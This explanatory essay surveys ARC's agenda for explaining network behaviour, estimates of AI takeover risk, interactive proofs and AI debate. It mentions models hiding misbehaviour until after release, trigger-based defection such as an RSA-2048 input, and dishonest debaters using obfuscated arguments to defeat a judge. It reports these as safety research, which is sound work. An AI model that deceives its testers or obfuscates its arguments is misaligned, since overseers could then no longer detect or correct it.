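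A disproof would count against the claim that explanations exist, which Christiano thinks is very likely true. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has long worried more about how to find explanations than about whether they exist. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC called the difficulty of finding them a natural candidate for the main technical risk.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes ARC's approach as a backup plan. He guesses there is a 20% to 30% chance that, before AI becomes broadly superhuman, developers will no longer be able to use existing alignment and control methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

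He gives ARC a roughly 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If that is independent of whether existing methods break down, there is a 2% to 3% chance that they break down and ARC's method is ready to replace them, and an 18% to 27% chance that they break down and ARC has no replacement ready. Without ARC's method as a possible backup, the chance of a breakdown with no replacement would rise to 20% to 30%.

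Christiano's estimate of what ARC will achieve over the next few years is smaller. His example is a cut in the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. This includes some benefits from smaller side results, so on his numbers a proof that trained networks lack explanations would raise the expected risk by at most 0.4 percentage points. Learning for certain that explanations exist would make much less difference. If "very likely" means 90%, it would increase the expected cut from 0.4 points to about 0.44.

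These are one person's guesses, and the small figure partly reflects how likely he thinks ARC is to fail anyway. The backup would matter most if existing methods failed. In that case, Christiano expects that slowing AI development would delay it by months or years, not decades, and he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not. People would have to find another approach in that time, or agree not to build systems they cannot control.

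He also thinks that if ARC's technical bet fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC might still not learn which bet was wrong. A researcher who cannot explain a 432-parameter network cannot tell from that alone whether no explanation exists or the explanation is too hard to find.

### Matolcsi's case against the estimates

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he became sceptical of its plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he reports that ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious version a 10% to 20% chance. He gives it about 0%, and admits this might sound overconfident.

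Part of Matolcsi's doubt concerns the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture is that for every n divisible by four, there is an n-by-n grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. By a default estimate that treats pairs of rows as independent, almost certainly no such grids exist from n = 16 onwards, yet mathematicians have built them for every multiple of four below 668. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the pattern to continue, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. He concludes that ARC is more or less committed to the Hadamard conjecture being false or having a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

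His main objections to estimating tiny probabilities would stand even if every network had an explanation. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 8 out of a trillion prompts. If they always occur together, the figure is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true figure depends on what people type, so no explanation of the network can provide it.

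ARC answered that the estimator needs to know only as much as the model does. If the model's weights encode a link between untruthful and unkind prompts, an explanation should capture it. Matolcsi considers this a reasonable goal, but says that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what it means for an estimator to know as much as the model or its training process.

As a test question, Matolcsi asks how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten words drawn at random from a dictionary, to write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". A reply could reach that ending by a vast number of unlikely routes, and he thinks nobody could reliably add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web as it writes, the answer also depends on what is on the web.

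ARC could avoid estimating real-world rates by using the estimate only as a quantity to minimize in training. An attacker would propose distributions of inputs, and training would lower the estimate on each. But the attacker would have to describe a distribution of realistic inputs on which the model might misbehave, without being able to name one such input. The estimator would also have to be accurate enough that training did not exploit its errors. For a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, the training signal would be too small to have any effect.

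Matolcsi also pointed to ARC's results. In the discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, he called Wu and Hilton's experiments a negative but inconclusive result for ARC's ideas, because the method that ARC inspired did worse than the baseline. ARC has since beaten sampling at probabilities of about two in a million, which answers some of his doubt about whether such estimates can work at all. But it did so on networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, so his objection about real prompts remains.

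An ARC researcher commenting on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* in 2025 conceded that one of the biggest objections was small estimates getting "lost in the noise". The researcher defended a more limited goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works on neural networks, as likely to be useful for something. After further discussion, the researcher agreed that any realistic application would also have to handle facts that a model learns from data.

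A 2026 reply there, evidently by Christiano, describes a change of plan on that point. In 2025 ARC expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. The danger was that ARC might then also accept "the model tells the truth" as a brute fact. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to accept brute facts only about data from an unknown source. It could accept that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", because that is simple, but not that a particular model always behaves nicely, because that statement is about as complicated as the model.

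This makes the agenda clearer but more vulnerable. Under the older plan, ARC could have treated a regularity with no explanation as a brute fact and moved on. If the conjecture is false for trained networks, some of their behaviour will have no explanation, and the new plan has no way to handle it.

### Proof by questioning

A guarantee can rest on an *interactive proof* instead of a written explanation. In such a proof, a fast checker exchanges messages with an untrusted prover that has unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the checker of any true statement, and no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

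*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two networks of points and links. The prover wants to show that they differ in structure, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one network, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin toss, so the prover can only guess. A bluffing prover has about one chance in a million of answering correctly 20 times in a row. Nobody knows whether there is always a short written proof that two networks differ in structure when they do.

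Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. These include every question in coNP, and therefore whether a circuit has property P. The standard method, the *sum-check protocol*, verifies a count of the hits. For a circuit with n = 20 and 400 layers, it works like this:

1. For each of the 8,000 gates, the checker writes a formula that equals 1 if the gate's outputs follow from its inputs and 0 otherwise. It multiplies the formulas together, with the last 20 wires set to 0 at the start and the end. The product is 1 for a correct record of a run that produces a hit, and 0 for any other record. Adding it up over all possible records gives the number of hits.
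2. The prover asserts that the total is 0.
3. The prover replaces the first bit of the record with an unknown, t, and sends the total as a function of t. This function is a quadratic, because each bit appears in at most two gates. The checker confirms that its values at t = 0 and t = 1 add up to the asserted total.
4. The checker picks a random number r, and the prover has to justify the quadratic's value at t = r in the same way, using the next bit.
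5. After 24,020 rounds, no bits are left. The checker calculates the product itself at the random numbers it chose and compares the result with the prover's last value.

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. If the circuit has a hit, a prover who asserts 0 has to send a wrong quadratic in the first round. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the random r almost always leaves the prover with another false value to defend. With a prime near 2⁶¹, a dishonest prover has about a 2 in 100 trillion chance of escaping detection across all 24,020 rounds. The prover's messages total about half a megabyte.

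The honest prover must do far more work than the checker. Even the first quadratic is a sum that depends on all 2⁴⁰ inputs, or 2²⁰⁰ at n = 100. No shortcut is likely to work for every circuit. If a fast program could always do the prover's work, anyone could run it with the checker and quickly find out whether any circuit has property P. Every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised algorithm, which few theorists believe.

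A company might still know a shortcut for the particular circuit it built. But the prover's program would then be a short explanation. A verifier could read the program, run both sides of the conversation with its own random questions, and accept if the checker was convinced. Under the standard assumptions that let a deterministic algorithm replace a randomised one, this would be the kind of verifier the conjecture requires. So if the conjecture is false, then for any polynomial limit on size and running time, some circuits with property P have no prover within the limit. Interactive proofs could cover these circuits only with provers that nobody could feasibly run.

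Experiments with language models as provers do not solve this problem. Shu and colleagues gave ten models 100 proof tasks, 40 of which required several rounds of questions. Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 21 of the 40, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra passed about 9. The researchers built a hidden structure into each task that made a specialised solution possible, and checked that a strong model could finish within ten minutes once it knew the structure. The tasks therefore resemble only those safe networks that have an explanation.

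### Debate between AI systems

*Debate* replaces the single prover with two AI systems that argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge can settle any question that debate can settle by reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

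The main tool is cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate in a computation. The other, Bob, either accepts these values or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that gate. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to locate the gate and 3 to check it.

In a debate over property P, the opponent has the hard task of finding a hit before cross-examination can settle whether it is real. No feasible opponent could find one at n = 100, and neither could a critic of an estimator's explanations, so the opponent's failure to name one would be almost no evidence of safety.

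Research on debate has therefore turned to debaters with limited computing power. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Barnes showed in 2020 that the existing protocols could fail with such debaters because of *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can argue for a false conclusion in many small steps, at least one of them wrong, so that neither side can find the bad step. Doubly-efficient debate, a version from 2024, works for limited debaters but on a narrower class of problems.

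*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol for a broader class. A prover splits a statement into smaller ones, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument splits into solvable parts and is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones.

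The obvious argument for property P is extremely unstable because it makes one statement for each input, about 10⁶⁰ at n = 100, and a single false statement overturns the conclusion. An honest prover would need an argument with robust steps that a limited system can check, which is close to what ARC means by an explanation. If a safe network had no such argument, the debate would end in a false alarm.

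All these methods also need a precise statement to prove. Aaronson points out that theorems about interactive proofs assume the statement has already been put in mathematical form, and suggests that formalising "this AI will be nice" may be 90% of the problem. ARC's catastrophe detector would supply such a statement, but only to the extent that the detector recognises every catastrophe.

### Practice without guarantees

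Most safety work would continue unchanged if the conjecture were false. *Returning to ARC* sorts the large majority of current alignment research into shaping how models generalise from training, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. None of this work depends on every network having an explanation. Training on behaviour cannot distinguish two models that act alike on the training inputs, so developers already bet that a model which behaves well there will behave well elsewhere. For common failures, and for low-stakes ones that retraining can repair, it is therefore largely right that a false conjecture would remove only a guarantee nobody had.

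The bet is hardest to check when a model has a reason to hide its behaviour. Aaronson observes that any model a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it loves humans and wants only to be helpful, whether or not it will act that way after release. He describes progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical, and the fear is that empirical methods will stop working when they matter most.

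Combining many such methods may not help much either. If five methods each had an independent 25% chance of breaking down, all five would fail together about once in 1,000 cases. Christiano thinks the methods' failures are highly correlated, and if they were perfectly correlated, all five would fail together a quarter of the time. He values ARC's approach because he expects it to work even if training reliably produces models that do whatever training rewards. Ambitious interpretability research, which aims to understand networks well enough to train against what it finds, is the largest exception he names to his three categories. If trained networks had behaviour with no explanation, that research would also face serious problems.
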